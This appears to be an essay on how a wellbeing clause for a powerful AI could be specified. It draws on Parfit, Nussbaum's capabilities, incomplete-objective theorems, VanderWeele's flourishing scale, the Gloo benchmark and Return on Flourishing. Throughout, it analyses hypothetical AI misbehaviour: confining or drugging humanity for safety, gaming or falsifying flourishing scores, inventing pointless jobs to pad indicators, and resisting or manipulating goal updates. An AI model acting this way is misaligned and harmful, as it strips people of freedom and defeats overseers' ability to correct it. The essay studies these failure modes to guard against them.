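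An automatic classifier produced these figures by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. These criteria are a much better training target than a thumbs-up, because a response can't meet them just by pleasing the user. They are still a proxy, and a model trained heavily on them might learn to disagree for show or to defend a mistaken position. Human reviewers could look for this, but they would need to examine conversations that the classifier had passed.

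Many people benefit from these systems, though most of the evidence for this consists of users' own reports or a developer's assessment of its own product. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary of its study, describes the influence of AI in personal matters as helpful and often empowering in the vast majority of cases. Participants in the three-week trial also said their conversations with the sycophantic AI were helpful.

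Fewer trials measure wellbeing separately. Ruan and colleagues found relatively little research on the causal effect of chatbots on mental health or flourishing. Two randomised trials from 2025, one led by Kirk and one by Luettgau, studied sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. People in Luettgau's trial readily followed the AI's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their wellbeing.

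## Objective lists and the goods they leave out

Users can approve of a chatbot that leaves them no better off, and a drugged prisoner can feel wonderful while having no friends and nothing to do. A designer could respond by writing a wellbeing clause that requires the AI to provide knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. Pleasant feelings and high ratings would then no longer be enough to satisfy the clause. This approach relies on the objective-list account of wellbeing.

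### What philosophers put on the list

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, defined objective-list theories as holding that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The goods he suggests include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. The bads he suggests include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. Nozick's experience machine deceives its users, guarded cells deprive people of liberty, and an AI that rewires people to enjoy lying on the ground manipulates them.

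Parfit did not commit himself to this theory, but he showed why satisfying desires may not be enough. He imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. The person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose and always has one at hand. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the injection improves the person's life, so an AI whose mandate defined wellbeing this way would have a reason to addict everyone. Counting only preferences about one's life as a whole avoids this result, because people would prefer not to be addicts. But Parfit also discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If that isn't the best life for him, something besides his preferences must explain why.

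Some objective lists count more strongly against confinement than others. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. An AI could give prisoners comfortable cells, good company, difficult games and opportunities to be kind, and they might then do well on most of these six goods. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) gives autonomy as an example of a basic good, and confinement directly restricts it.

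Fletcher also distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong actions, while divine command theory explains that they are wrong because God forbids them. A bare list gives an AI little help with new cases, such as whether a person's attachment to a chatbot counts as friendship.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

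The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written a more detailed list. She and the economist Amartya Sen are the best-known advocates of the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what each person is able to do and be. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) argues that a decent political order must secure at least an ample minimum of ten central capabilities for every citizen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that she wants national constitutions to guarantee them.

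The last two columns below show whether people would still have each capability on her list under two of the plans from the worked ranking.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do | Comfortable cells | Drugged confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | live to the end of a life of normal length | yes | yes |
| Bodily health | have good health, food and shelter | yes | probably |
| Bodily integrity | move freely, be safe from assault, make choices about sex and reproduction | no | no |
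| Senses, imagination and thought | think and create, with education and free expression | partly | no |
| Emotions | love, grieve and feel justified anger | partly | no |
| Practical reason | form a view of a good life and plan one's own | partly | no |
| Affiliation | live with others, assemble freely and have equal dignity | no | no |
| Other species | live in relation to animals, plants and nature | partly | no |
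| Play | laugh and enjoy recreation | yes | doubtful |
| Control over one's environment | take part in politics, own property and seek work | no | no |

Even comfortable confinement fails on movement, association and control over one's surroundings. Drugging the prisoner doesn't help, because pleasure is only part of the fourth item and the drugs remove other capabilities the prisoner would otherwise keep.

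Nussbaum bases the list on human dignity, which she distinguishes from satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without much education, but she thinks a school that fails to develop their minds does not respect their dignity. She also requires that every person have the minimum of each item on the list, so an AI following it could not confine a hundred thousand AI researchers on the grounds that everybody else was free, as it might under Goertzel's majority clause.

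Her list describes what governments owe people, and she doesn't intend it as a complete account of a good life. It still suits a wellbeing clause fairly well, because an AI able to confine humanity would have more power over people than any government has.

### Having a capability and using it

Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities, which are opportunities such as being able to eat well. She calls the use of an opportunity, such as actually eating well, a functioning. In an example she takes from Sen, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Under a clause about nutrition, the AI would treat them alike, while a clause about capabilities would require it to help the starving person and leave the other alone.

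The distinction also applies to the people in Muehlhauser and Helm's example who want only to lie on the ground. Nussbaum counts lying peacefully in the grass as a functioning, and there is nothing wrong with it. Someone who chooses to lie there could get up and do something else, but the machine has left the rewired people no real alternative.

Nussbaum separates internal capabilities from combined ones. Internal capabilities are a person's developed abilities, such as skills, knowledge and confidence. Combined capabilities are those abilities together with the outside conditions needed to use them. A government that educates its citizens and then censors them has given them the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one. A locked cell similarly blocks abilities that a prisoner still has. Rewiring destroys the abilities themselves, so if an AI made everyone unable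 to want to leave, unlocking the doors afterward wouldn't restore their combined capabilities.

People must also be able to rely on their capabilities. Nussbaum takes this idea of capability security from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. She illustrates it with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, India, whose brothers lent her money. The loan gave Vasanti new opportunities, but her brothers could demand repayment at any time. A later loan from a women's organisation was secure as long as she kept up the payments. By this standard, an open door is not enough if the AI can lock it whenever its estimate of the danger rises. Making people feel secure would not meet the standard either, because Nussbaum treats security as a matter of fact.

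### Who chooses the items and the minimums

Nussbaum does not claim that her list is final. Anyone may argue that an item is less important than she thinks, in which case ordinary politics should decide how much protection it gets. She defends including play by pointing to women who work all day, then do all the housework, and have little time left for friendships, politics or rest. She wants such disputes settled by good arguments rather than a count of supporters, because injustice can distort what people want.

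Nussbaum leaves the details of her list largely to each nation's constitution, courts and legislature. Within limits, they decide how high to set the minimum for each item, and she advises them to choose a level that is ambitious but possible. This arrangement is harder to reproduce for an AI that governs the world. Nussbaum notes that no world government accountable to everyone exists to interpret the list globally. An AI that interpreted the list itself could define "moving freely" as walking around a large enclosure.

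A designer also has to decide whether to list bad things separately. Parfit's version does, but *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects do not directly reduce wellbeing. On this view, a deceived person may lack knowledge and suffer bad effects, but the false belief itself does not make them worse off. A designer who accepted this view would need a separate rule against deception to make the AI treat a lie as worse than silence.

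### Weights, minimums and conflicts

Fletcher gives no weights for his six goods and leaves open whether a good life needs some of each, but an AI would need an answer. The obvious method is to score each good and add up the scores, but this lets a large amount of one make up for the loss of another.

Suppose an AI scores each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities from 0 to 10. A free society scores 7 on each, for a total of 70. Keeping people in lavish cells scores 10 on seven of them and 1 on each of bodily integrity, affiliation and control over one's environment, for a total of 73. The cells get the higher total despite scoring low on the three items meant to exclude them. If the designer instead requires at least 5 on every item, those three scores rule out the cells, while the free society still qualifies.

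Nussbaum denies that having more of some goods makes up for being denied another. If a government violates someone's religious freedom, that person has a valid complaint even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. Parfit gives another reason to distrust adding up value. He compares fifty years of outstanding life with an indefinitely long life that is always just worth living. If each extra day adds a little value, enough dull days will outweigh the fifty years, though he believes the shorter life is better. An AI that added up days this way would rank long, dull, safe confinement very highly.

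However, people weigh some goods against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a well-paid job far from friends and family. A reasonable person might accept or refuse it. Minimums allow such choices as long as nobody falls below them, which seems a good compromise. But if the AI maximises survival and treats the list only as a set of limits, it has no reason to give people more than the minimum of any good that reduces safety.

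Minimums can also conflict. Nussbaum describes poor parents who need their children's wages to survive and so cannot send them to school. She calls such a choice tragic because every option wrongs somebody, even when one is clearly better. The proper response is to look for a way to remove the conflict. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to families than the lost wages, and nearly eliminated illiteracy.

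A powerful AI might be very good at finding solutions like Kerala's. But a plan that meets every minimum may not exist yet, so the AI would also need instructions for the time before it finds one. The most dangerous conflict is between life and free movement, because both are on the list and an AI could cite the first to justify a lockdown. Treating life as a minimum helps, because it only requires a life of normal length, but the survival mandate still rewards the last tenth of a percentage point of safety.

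### Paternalism

One objection to a list is that it lets some people decide how others should live. Nussbaum replies that governments should promote capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the ability to be healthy. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended policies that push people towards healthy lives, but Nussbaum and Sen disagree because they value choice highly.

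She allows some exceptions. Schooling can be compulsory for children because they need it to have choices as adults. Governments must treat people with respect even if they would trade respect for money, and must forbid slavery even if people agree to it by contract. She leaves hard drugs and dangerous sports mostly to politics. Her list therefore doesn't settle whether an AI may offer people a drip they can leave, although the ban on voluntary slavery suggests an objection to a drip they can't leave.

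Critics doubt that the exceptions are so limited. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) identifies five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings as well as opportunities. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) argues that only a theory that also valued freedom as such, whatever people might do with it, would avoid paternalism entirely. Selecting ten important freedoms involves a judgement about how people should live.

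A clause based only on Carter's proposal would be risky, because an AI might replace important options with a larger number of trivial ones. Nussbaum's example of a capability that needs no special protection is being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. Someone could have ten thousand options like that and still be a prisoner. Some paternalism in choosing the items seems acceptable to rule out that kind of imprisonment.

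Fletcher instead replies that identifying what is good for people does not give anyone permission to force it on them. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a weak one when an AI has the list as its goal. If friendships raise its score, the AI has a reason to arrange them, by force if necessary, unless another rule forbids it. Wording the list in terms of capabilities provides part of that rule.

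### Goods that people do not want

In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) argues that every theory of wellbeing has to allow some alienation from one's own good, meaning that something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it. This is a reply to the common view that improvements in someone's wellbeing must "resonate" with that person. Fletcher shows that hedonism allows such alienation with the case of an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, since hedonism implies that pleasure is good for him anyway.

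Some goods on an objective list involve the person's own attitudes. As Fletcher points out, friendship partly consists of positive attitudes, and nobody can achieve something without aiming at it. An AI therefore can't provide either to someone who is wholly indifferent. But a person can have knowledge and good health without caring about them.

Parfit ended his discussion with a theory that combines hedonism with an objective list. On this theory, pleasure in worthless things has little or no value, and the same is true of knowledge, love or rational activity that a person doesn't want. The best life contains these goods and a strong desire for them. A clause based on this theory would reject both the drip and a joyless programme of compulsory education. But the AI could raise its score by making people want whatever goods were easiest to supply. A clause based on Nussbaum's capabilities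 would create less of this incentive, because a person who ignores an opportunity still has it.

### What happens to goods left off the list

Any written list will probably omit something that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission is disastrous. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. The designer gives the AI a goal that mentions only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

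By their first theorem, if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a listed one, so it would not yet have settled.

An invented example shows how much this can cost. Let s, h and a be the resources that go to safety, health and autonomy, with a total of 30. The true value of a plan is

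ln s + ln h + ln a,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before, and value falls without limit as any good approaches zero. The best plan gives 10 to each good. If the designer forgets autonomy, the AI maximises ln s + ln h and moves resources from autonomy to the other two.

| Autonomy | Safety and health, each | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
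| 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| 0.001 | 14.9995 | 5.42 | −1.49 |

The AI's preferred plan is 15, 15 and 0. As autonomy falls from 1 to 0.001, the AI's score rises by less than 0.07 while true value falls by almost 7.

Early results can look good. If people start with 5, 5 and 20, true value is 6.21, and the AI raises it to 6.91 before ruining it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a system that recommends online content. Its designer valued advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Whichever two of these the goal included, the system eventually made things worse overall.

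The second theorem states that optimising an incomplete goal eventually pushes true value below any level one cares to name, if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, so no good can make up for unlimited losses of another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Omissions can do little or no harm when these conditions fail. If true value were simply s + h + a, the plan without autonomy would be worth 30, the same as an equal split. If something outside the AI's control kept autonomy at 5 or above, leaving it off the list would only reduce value from 6.91 to 6.66.

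The model also treats goods as competitors for resources, but some goods help to produce others. Wolff and de-Shalit call such goods "fertile functionings", and Nussbaum agrees that affiliation is a plausible example. An AI that had to keep people healthy might therefore let them have friends even if friendship were not on its list. But it would provide only as much friendship as health required, and none if a pill kept people equally healthy.

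Later work on Goodhart's law reached more varied conclusions, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows for cases where optimizing an imperfect measure does no harm. That paper averages over the outcomes that score well, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an AI that takes resources from whatever its goal omits. Their model seems closer to an AI that runs a society, provided safety and freedom compete.

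### Repairing an incomplete list

Adding a minimum prevents the worst result without requiring exact weights. If the AI must keep autonomy at 1 or more, it chooses 1 for autonomy and 14.5 for each of the other two goods, which gives a value of 5.35. The designer doesn't need to know that 10 is ideal, since any minimum from 3 to 20 gives a value above 6.2, but does need to remember to include autonomy.

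To protect goods that nobody remembered to list, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose making the AI leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This rule would stop an AI from confining free people to make them safer, but unless freedom was on the list, it would also stop the AI from freeing people already in unjust prisons. They acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

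People could also update the goal at regular intervals. This doesn't help against an AI that destroys an omitted good for a trivial gain, because the only safe response is to switch it off at once. But if the AI wastes nothing, people can guarantee some improvement by naming the attributes that matter most at the time and changing the goal before conditions have changed too much. The AI must work slowly enough for people to react and must not interfere with the updates. Goertzel's Nanny would not qualify because it has an inhibition against changing its goals. An AI that drugged the people who choose the next goal would not qualify either.

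Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible outcome, at least in the model. Suppose safety has 4 units, health 10 and autonomy 16, for a value of 6.46. An extra unit is worth most for safety and least for autonomy, so people tell the AI to optimise safety and autonomy and leave health alone. The AI moves 6 units from autonomy to safety, so each good has 10. The method requires people to know how much they value each good at every step, including the goods that are not in the current goal.

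### A list with perfect observation

If an AI could perfectly observe all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities in every person, a separate minimum for each would rule out bare cells, comfortable cells and drugged confinement. These minimums would also rule out Nozick's tank, where friendships and achievements can be fake, and the rewired people lying on the ground. Extra pleasure or safety could not make up for falling below any minimum. No clause about reported or felt wellbeing would rule out all five outcomes, even with perfect measurement.

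The clause would also have to allow free societies. If it required every minimum for everyone immediately, it would rule out all existing societies along with the prisons. Nussbaum gives the example of poor single mothers in the United States who must choose between good child care and a decent standard of living. The designer would need a further rule for comparing plans that fall short, and a rule that only counted shortfalls could again rank a well-run prison above a poor but free country.

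Enforcing the list could also be very intrusive. Bodily integrity includes safety from domestic violence, which an AI might prevent most reliably by watching every home. But the list protects people from unwarranted searches, and Nussbaum wants policies to respect personal privacy. An AI that followed her list would therefore have to accept some uncertainty about whether people have the capabilities it is supposed to secure.

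## Measuring flourishing for AI

No AI will observe Nussbaum's ten capabilities perfectly in every person, so a clause based on such a list would have to rely on scores. Wellbeing researchers already use surveys to score flourishing, and since 2025 others have adapted their scales to AI. Scores make a clause precise enough for an AI to follow, but also let the AI satisfy the clause by changing the numbers.

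### Twelve survey questions

Both AI measures discussed below build on a scale by Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard. VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, defined flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He chose five domains that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake, then added financial stability as a sixth because it helps the others last. People answer two questions about each domain, rating each from 0 to 10.

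| Domain | What the two questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Happiness | satisfaction with life; how happy the person usually feels |
| Health | physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | whether the person's activities are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose |
| Character | always acting to promote good; giving up some happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | contentment with relationships; whether they are as satisfying as the person wants |
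| Financial stability | worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

A higher score is always better, so a 10 on the last two questions means never worrying. VanderWeele saw no clear way to weight the domains and proposed adding up the scores.

He wanted more than a question about satisfaction because a person can feel satisfied with life and still be depraved, friendless or "entirely dependent upon narcotics". The extra questions would catch some of these cases, since a satisfied addict might admit to poor health or bad relationships. But all twelve answers depend on how people see their own lives, and a good enough drug could improve someone's opinion of their friendships along with their mood.

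Researchers now use the scale in the Global Flourishing Study, which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers, from 202,898 people in 22 countries. The average of the twelve answers was highest in Indonesia (8.10), Israel (7.87) and the Philippines (7.71), and lowest in Japan (5.89), Turkey (6.32) and the United Kingdom (6.79). The United States averaged 7.11. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because translations differ and people in different countries use the scale differently.

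Across all the countries, flourishing was roughly flat between the ages of 18 and 49 and then rose, whereas earlier research had mostly found that life satisfaction was lowest in middle age. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for those who never attended. Because these figures compare different people, they don't show what would happen if an AI acted on them by making everyone attend. Some patterns also vary by country. Married people scored higher than single people in most places but lower in India and Tanzania.

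The study has since added mainland China, which brought the total to 207,919 people, but many have dropped out. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0% took part in the second wave and 53.6% in the third. People who missed the second wave had averaged 7.06 in the first, compared with 7.16 for those who returned. The researchers adjust for such losses, but an AI that reported the unadjusted average could claim a small improvement just because less happy people had stopped answering.

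None of the twelve questions is about whether people can leave, choose their work or refuse an order. Suppose an AI confines people comfortably, guarantees them food and housing, and abolishes their bills. Suppose also that they answer 10 to both questions about worry and average 7 on the other ten, slightly below the American average of 7.18 on those ten. Their overall score would be (20 + 70) / 12 = 7.5, higher than the scores of the United States and 16 other countries in the study.

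Some psychological scales include autonomy, but VanderWeele doubted that everyone would want to give weight to every item on them. He pointed out that a question about life satisfaction lets people weigh things for themselves. The Global Flourishing Study asks about freedom, but the twelve-question index leaves it out. Adding the question might help less than it seems. Indonesians gave the highest average answer on freedom, while freedom was a relative weak point in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The answers probably reflect what people expect as well as what they are allowed to do, and an AI could change their expectations.

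### A benchmark for chatbot answers

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a standard test that lets developers compare AI models, built from VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. Many of the researchers work for Gloo, a technology company that serves faith groups.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark had 1,229 questions. More than three quarters had a fixed correct answer, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest asked for advice, such as how people can tell whether they are isolating themselves too much. A second language model, playing an expert in the relevant dimension of flourishing, graded each reply to these by answering 25 yes-or-no questions that carried different weights. A reply gained 5 points for following at least 75% of the dimension's principles and 2 for exceptional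 compassion, but lost 100 if it would promote harmful behaviour, which reduced its score to zero.

The grader also scored replies on other dimensions that they touched on. If a model suggested discussing retirement savings with relatives, its reply could earn a score for relationships as well as finances. Each dimension therefore had three scores: one for factual questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for relevant advice given elsewhere. Hilliard and colleagues combined these three with a geometric mean, then combined the seven dimensions in the same way. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product:

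(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n).

None of the 28 models reached 90, a target that Hilliard and colleagues called somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and xAI's Grok 3 with 67. A small Llama model scored lowest, at 44. On average the models scored 81 on finances and 35 on faith.

Scores rose sharply after Gloo revised the test. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, explain that expert reviewers had found too many factual questions on subjects such as character and faith, so the team cut the set to 807 questions and rebalanced it. On the new questions, o3 scored 84, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* (2025). For the older models, most of the improvement probably came from the new test, though Gloo attributed the general rise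 to progress in AI. Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model that does not change after release, went from 59 to 74.

In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), four OpenAI models scored highest of the 36 models tested in June 2026, with 83 or 84. GPT-5.1's score fell from 83 to 79 between December and June, although the test setup was the same. Gloo uses two other OpenAI models as graders and acknowledges that it can't control how they change.

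Changing the grading criteria had a larger effect. When Skytland and colleagues graded answers to the same questions by Christian criteria, scores fell by about 17 points overall and 31 on faith. By those criteria, models that Gloo had tuned on Christian material averaged 79 on faith, compared with 49 for the leading closed models. Grading this way is reasonable for a church that wants a chatbot that shares its beliefs. But when a wellbeing clause covers everyone, the people who write the criteria partly decide what counts as a good life for everyone.

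Even if everybody accepted its criteria, the benchmark would measure a model's answers rather than how people's lives go. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require a long-term study. An AI could give excellent advice about friendship to someone it had imprisoned. The grading questions also reward persuasive replies, and none of the 25 covers whether a reply leaves the decision to the user. Some of the points have little to do with wellbeing. One thorough answer about chronic foot pain scored 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources. A developer could raise the score by training the model to add citations, but this would not relieve the user's pain.

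### What a geometric mean does

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a model's strengths would not hide a serious weakness. If an AI scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh, the arithmetic mean is 550 / 7, or 78.6, while the geometric mean is (90⁶ × 10)^(1/7), or 65.8.

The lavish cells described earlier narrowly beat the free society when the AI added up each one's scores on Nussbaum's capabilities. The free society wins if the AI uses the geometric mean instead, with 7 against 5.0 for the cells.

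Strong scores can still make up for part of a weakness. If the six scores of 90 rise to 100 and the seventh stays at 10, the geometric mean increases from 65.8 to 72.0. A separate minimum of 50 for each dimension would reject the AI in both cases. The geometric mean also penalizes moderately uneven scores only slightly. In the first test, o3's scores ranged from 43 to 88, and an ordinary average would have given it about 73 instead of 72.

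Neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean reveals a false score. If six scores are 90 and the seventh is 10, recording the 10 as 90 raises the arithmetic mean by 11.4 points and the geometric mean by 24.2. The geometric mean therefore gives an AI a stronger reason to attend to whatever is going worst, as its designers wanted, but also a stronger reason to falsify that score. A minimum has the same drawback, because one false entry can make a rejected plan acceptable.

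### Return on Flourishing

In August 2026, Ruan and colleagues proposed a measure for judging AI systems by their effects on people and the environment. Two of them work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the third at the consultancy WTW. They call the measure Return on Flourishing. It combines physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing in a weighted sum:

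F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW.

The letters stand for the six dimensions in that order, and the weights, ω, add up to 1. A further set of weights can give some people's flourishing more importance than others', for instance to reduce inequality. The return is the gain in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

RoF = ΔF / C.

A ratio like this can favour cheap ways of raising the measured F. Suppose a housing programme raises F by 5 points at a cost of 10, a return of 0.5. Rewording a survey question raises the measured F by 1 point at a cost of 0.1, a return of 10. An AI that ranked plans by return would reword the question.

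Ruan and colleagues also propose building flourishing into what AI systems optimise:

R = αΠ + βF.

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 once very capable AI has made most goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. (α would presumably have to shrink too, though the formula doesn't specify this.) If Π is instead the probability of survival, R is the same kind of weighted sum as in the worked ranking, with F in place of W. Increasing β then protects people only if F is lower in confinement.

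Elsewhere in the paper, Ruan and colleagues say people should use the measure as a decision aid, "not as an autonomous scalar objective" that overrides rights and duties. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because an AI that maximised R with β close to 1 would treat F as almost its only objective. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since they say the measure is not ready to serve as a reward for AI and still needs calibration, independent validation and democratic control. Calibration would not remove the difficulty, though, because Goodhart's law applies even to an accurate index.

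A better way to reconcile the two statements is to let the AI maximise R only among plans that people have already approved. Ruan and colleagues would ordinarily approve or expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions:

1. It produces a positive return compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
3. No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
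4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about cause.
5. It does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs, in stages over a year so that departments still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, financial security and meaning. This might count as a success in an ordinary business review. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining and letting workers help plan the changes. This is a sensible use of the measure, and it doesn't require an AI to maximise anything.

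### The indicators in comfortable cells

Ruan and colleagues would calculate F by combining surveys with records of people's behavior and living conditions. Their list of indicators is a starting point, but it is detailed enough to test against the case of an AI that keeps everyone in comfortable cells with good food, medical care and company.

| Dimension | Would probably stay good or improve | Would probably get worse | What an AI could fake or manipulate |
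|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | injuries, preventable deaths, access to care | little | self-rated health |
| Emotional | access to mental-health services | life satisfaction, stress | happiness and distress, by using drugs |
| Financial | food, housing, worry about bills | employment | employment, by inventing pointless jobs |
| Relational | time with others, practical support | civic participation, dignity | civic participation, by setting up powerless councils |
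| Spiritual | religious and contemplative practice | moral agency, acting on one's values | answers about purpose and agency |
| Planetary | emissions, habitats, use of resources | access to green space, connection to nature | environmental readings |

Planetary wellbeing gives the AI another reason to confine people, since people who stay indoors in compact buildings drive less and leave more room for wildlife. Adding even a worthwhile goal like this one to a clause can therefore make confinement score better.

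Autonomy is not one of the six dimensions. It appears only within others, as "meaningful economic choice" in the definition of financial wellbeing and as moral agency among the spiritual indicators. None of the suggested financial indicators directly measures economic choice, and freedom of movement does not appear in any dimension.

In an example with invented scores, a free society scores 7 on every dimension. The comfortable cells score 9 on physical, financial and planetary wellbeing, 6 on emotional, and 5 on relational and spiritual. With equal weights, the cells average 7.17, which is higher than the free society's 7. They would also meet a required minimum of 5 on each dimension. A geometric mean lowers their score to 6.9, just below the free society's, but if better company raises their relational score to 6, their geometric mean rises to 7.1.

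### How much the safeguards help

Combining different sources of data would make some kinds of cheating harder. Drugged people might report great happiness, but they would probably stop volunteering and joining community groups, and an inspector could notice the mismatch. As with the nursing homes, the advantage depends on who keeps the records. An AI that ran the hospitals, the employment offices and the survey could make all the sources agree. Some records are ambiguous even without tampering. Ruan and colleagues note that greater use of support services may mean that people are worse off or that help has become easier to get.

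Minimum levels are the strongest of the safeguards, but here they apply to whole dimensions. Suppose the spiritual score is the average of the six survey items that Ruan and colleagues suggest, and that confined people rate moral agency at 1 and the other five items, such as hope and inner peace, at 8. The average is 6.8, so the dimension passes a minimum of 5 even though people have almost no say in what they do. A separate minimum for autonomy would catch this. Ruan and colleagues designed their list so that others could extend it, and they mention an older scale, by the psychologist Carol Ryff, that treats autonomy as a separate component.

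The limit on group losses fills a gap in Goertzel's majority clause. If an AI confined a hundred thousand AI researchers, the world average would hardly change, but the researchers would suffer an obvious loss. Someone would have to measure them as a group to detect it, because the loss would not show up in averages by country, age or sex. An AI that chose the categories could choose ones that hid it.

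Letting the public choose the weights is fairer than leaving the choice to the company or government that deploys the AI, and it can change the outcome. In the example above, if the public raises the weight on relationships from one sixth to one quarter and splits the rest equally, the cells' score drops from 7.17 to 6.95 and the free society scores higher. The fourth condition would flag a result this sensitive to the weights. But the cells with better company pass this test, because they score 7.2 even with the new weights. Weights also can't make freedom of movement count if nobody measures it, so the public would need to choose the dimensions and indicators as well.

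All five conditions assume that someone other than the AI decides whether a project goes ahead. The first also requires a comparison group. The imaginary company can compare departments that have the new system with departments still waiting for it, and its managers can stop halfway through the year. An AI that confined all of humanity at once would leave no comparison group, so it would have to estimate for itself how well people would have lived if it had left them free.

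## Leaving flourishing to the people concerned

Someone has to decide what goes into a flourishing score before an AI can raise it. *Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, proposes leaving much of that decision to the people whose lives it affects. The AI would support their own ideas of a good life instead of maximising one definition of it. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

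### User-authored flourishing

The paper contrasts positive alignment with most work on AI safety, which it calls negative alignment because that work focuses on preventing harm. A system can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter people or make them dependent. Laukkonen and colleagues would prefer an AI that resembles a good doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and gives advice but lets the client make the final choice.

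Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities choose the goals an AI pursues for them. Some people may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may want one that holds them to a long-term aim, for example by reminding them to practise the piano when they would rather watch television. Both kinds of user have authorised the help they get, which Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. The alternative is technocratic imposition, where somebody else sets the user's goals.

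They warn against AI that treats wellbeing "as a single objective to maximize". The parts of flourishing trade off against each other differently across cultures and stages of life, so a single scale hides a judgement about what matters. Good lives may also include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering, which an AI maximising happiness would try to remove. The warning applies to W in the worked ranking, since an AI that isn't trying to raise W has no reason to drug people to raise it.

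This doesn't mean satisfying every preference, since people often prefer flattery to the truth. The AI should help users act on their considered goals, and the users should decide what those are. The paper is less careful about this when it discusses AI memory, where it suggests that systems which put long-term projects ahead of impulsive requests could act as "curators of the user's flourishing". A curator chooses what to keep, so an AI in that role would decide which of a person's wishes count.

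### Proxies and reductionism

Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that anyone can write human flourishing into a fixed reward function. They compare the attempt to an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every future situation. They also warn against judging a system only by its outputs, since two systems can behave alike in tests but work differently inside. A high score on a flourishing benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot would do if it had more power.

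Developers still need something to measure, and studies that follow users for years are slow. The paper suggests several short-term signs of lasting benefit:

- changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others
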